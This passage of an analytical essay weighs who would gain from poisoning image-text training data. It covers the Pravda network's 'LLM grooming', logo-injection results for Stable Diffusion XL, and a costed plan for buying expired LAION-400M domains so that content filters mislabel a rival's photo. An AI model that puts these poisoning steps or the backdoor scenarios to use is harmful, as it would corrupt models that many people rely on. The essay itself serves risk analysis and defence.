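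DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network exists to influence language models. The American Sunlight Project, which named the practice "LLM grooming", wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The network therefore probably passes the first test. It comes close to passing the second because its articles are in Common Crawl, an archive that developers use. Nobody has shown that it passes the third. None of this work examined the images on the network's pages. LAION and DataComp also started from Common Crawl, so a future image-text dataset could collect those images with whatever captions the network chose.

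### Sellers who want their logo in the picture

A company could profit from a generator that puts its logo on every backpack it draws. *Silent Branding Attack*, whose altered images mostly got past human and AI reviewers, also measured how often the logo appeared in a model's output. The researchers used software to blend a logo into pictures, left the captions unchanged, and trained Stable Diffusion XL further on them. They then had the model generate 100 varied images and counted how many contained the logo. The figures below are averages over eight invented logos. The trigger columns give the results when the logo was tied to particular words.

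| Share of training images with the logo | Logo appears, ordinary prompts | Prompts containing "4K, high quality" | Prompts for a backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The cheap attack on a web-scale dataset can't reach these shares. A quarter of LAION-400M is about 100 million pictures, and even 1% is 4 million, a hundred times what $60 a year would have bought. The *Silent Branding Attack* paper assumes instead that a seller uploads an attractive ready-made dataset to a sharing site, and hobbyists use it to adapt their own generators. It also found that pictures from a poisoned generator can pass the logo on to the next model trained on them, so a popular set of generated images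 might spread the logo further than the seller could.

A seller who tried this would have trouble staying hidden, because the logo shows who benefits. The researchers also found that GPT-4o noticed the repeated logo when they showed it several altered pictures at once. A rival could plant the logo too, but to embarrass the company it represents.

Advertisers have easier ways to influence AI models than poisoning image-text data. DFRLab got Llama to recall a company's phone number and web address from its name, because the company had paid for ordinary publicity, a press release circulated by a Glassbridge-linked firm. The invented hot-dog champion that Schneier describes reached chatbots within a day through just a web page. No brand is known to have planted its logo in an image model's training data. The sources describe only experiments, which fail all three tests for a real-world attack.

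### Criminals and states

A criminal who sells banned images would benefit most from a backdoor in a content filter. But someone who chooses what to upload can also get past the finished filter by altering an image's pixels, which takes hours, while poisoning takes years. Poisoning makes more sense for a criminal who doesn't control the upload, such as an extortionist who threatens to have a shop's product photos blocked everywhere. To make that threat believable, the extortionist would first have to show that it had worked on somebody, which would be hard. No case of either kind of poisoning is publicly known.

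States are the most capable potential attackers, but they perhaps have the least need to poison image-text data. An intelligence service could afford to train full-sized test models and keep hundreds of domains for a decade. It might get a trigger that hides a vehicle or a face from any system built on a common open encoder. But the service couldn't choose which systems used the encoder, and its own country might use the same one. TechRadar notes that the models used in hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks, which would be a more precise target. The publicly known state-linked activity consists of propaganda in text. A patient service would also be the attacker most likely to leave no trace, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence against state poisoning than against poisoning by others.

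### Researchers

Researchers are the only people known to have bought domains from these lists to study poisoning. They gain publications and, if developers listen, safer datasets. Carlini and colleagues sent out no poisoned pictures, and the models that research teams poison normally stay in the laboratory, so their work fails at least one of the three tests by design. But researchers have made poisoning easier for others by publishing which datasets are exposed and, in Nightshade's case, by releasing a free, working tool. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI about their work before publishing it.

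### One attacker's decision

A political operator might want content filters to treat a rival's best-known photo as pornographic. The operator could buy expired domains that appear in LAION-400M, put the photo at 1,000 addresses whose captions are explicit, and wait until someone trains a popular model on the poisoned data.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Domain fees for one target photo | Up to $100 a year | Measured, at 2022–23 prices |
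| Work to find captions and run a server | $2,000, once | Guess |
| Downloads of LAION-400M | At least 10 a month, or 120 a year | Measured in 2022–23, may have changed |
| Chance that the downloader's checks let the swapped photo through | 50% | Guess |
| Chance that the model then learns the attack | 90% | Measured on ten photos in one model |
| Chance *q* that a download ends in a widely used model | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Guess |
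| Value of having the photo blocked | Unknown | Guess |

Multiplying the middle rows gives the number of widely used poisoned models the operator can expect each year:

120 × 0.5 × 0.9 × *q* = 54*q*

On average, an operator who pays the fees until the first success waits 1/(54*q*) years and spends $2,000 plus $100 per year.

| *q* | Average wait | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 years | $2,190 |
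| 1 in 1,000 | 18.5 years | $3,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 185 years | $20,500 |

The top row is almost certainly too generous, since it implies that LAION-400M alone was producing more than one widely used model a year. The middle row, at about one every eight years, is more plausible for an old dataset, though it leaves out the months between a download and a release. On that basis, the operator has about a 5% chance of success within a year. For an election next autumn, the $2,100 would be better spent on advertising, which the operator is certain to get.

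The calculation changes for an attacker with no deadline. In the middle row, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 42%, for no more than $3,000. Few people care enough about one photo to keep trying for ten years. But the same setup work could serve many targets, so an attacker with fifty photos to block, or fifty paying clients, would spread the $2,000 across all of them. The calculation also leaves out the risk of getting caught, which is small if hardly anyone checks but could badly damage the reputation of a company or a campaign.

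An artist would post the picture anyway, so running it through Nightshade adds only a few minutes of work. The artist doesn't need a particular model to fail, and gains something if developers merely become more careful. This is a good reason to expect more attempts from protesters than from criminals, even though a successful criminal attack would do more harm.

### What would change the incentives

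The attacker's gain is the number most likely to change. An attacker gains little by making a model misread photos while sorting holiday pictures. The gain would be larger if image models approved payments from photographed receipts, assessed insurance claims from pictures of damaged cars, or chose products for a shopping agent from their photos.

If the target is a model that approves payments, a modest payoff could turn poisoning from a hobbyist's gamble into something a criminal might consider. If a trigger on a fake receipt got $50 approved, and a gang used it a thousand times before anyone noticed, the gang would collect $50,000. With the same 1 in 1,000 guess for *q*, and a backdoor that works half as often as the filter attack did, the plan would be worth about $1,350 a year on average, against domain fees of perhaps a few hundred dollars. All of these figures are invented, and no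 experiment has planted a backdoor at the scale of LAION-400M.

Higher stakes would also make easier attacks more rewarding. A gang that can submit receipts can also alter their pixels, and would probably try that before waiting an average of 37 years for a backdoor. Poisoning would become the better choice mainly if companies got good at blocking altered inputs, or if the attacker did not supply or alter the input. That is most likely in content moderation, but it could also happen with shopping agents. A seller who had poisoned a widely used encoder to place its product near "best quality" would benefit each time a stranger's agent compared pictures, without submitting anything.

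Developers can change the other numbers. If everyone who downloaded LAION-400M checked hashes, the 50% in the table would fall close to zero, and no realistic gain would justify an attack. But whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the least careful team whose model becomes popular. That team has little reason to check hashes, because most of the losses from a poisoned encoder would fall on the people who build on it.
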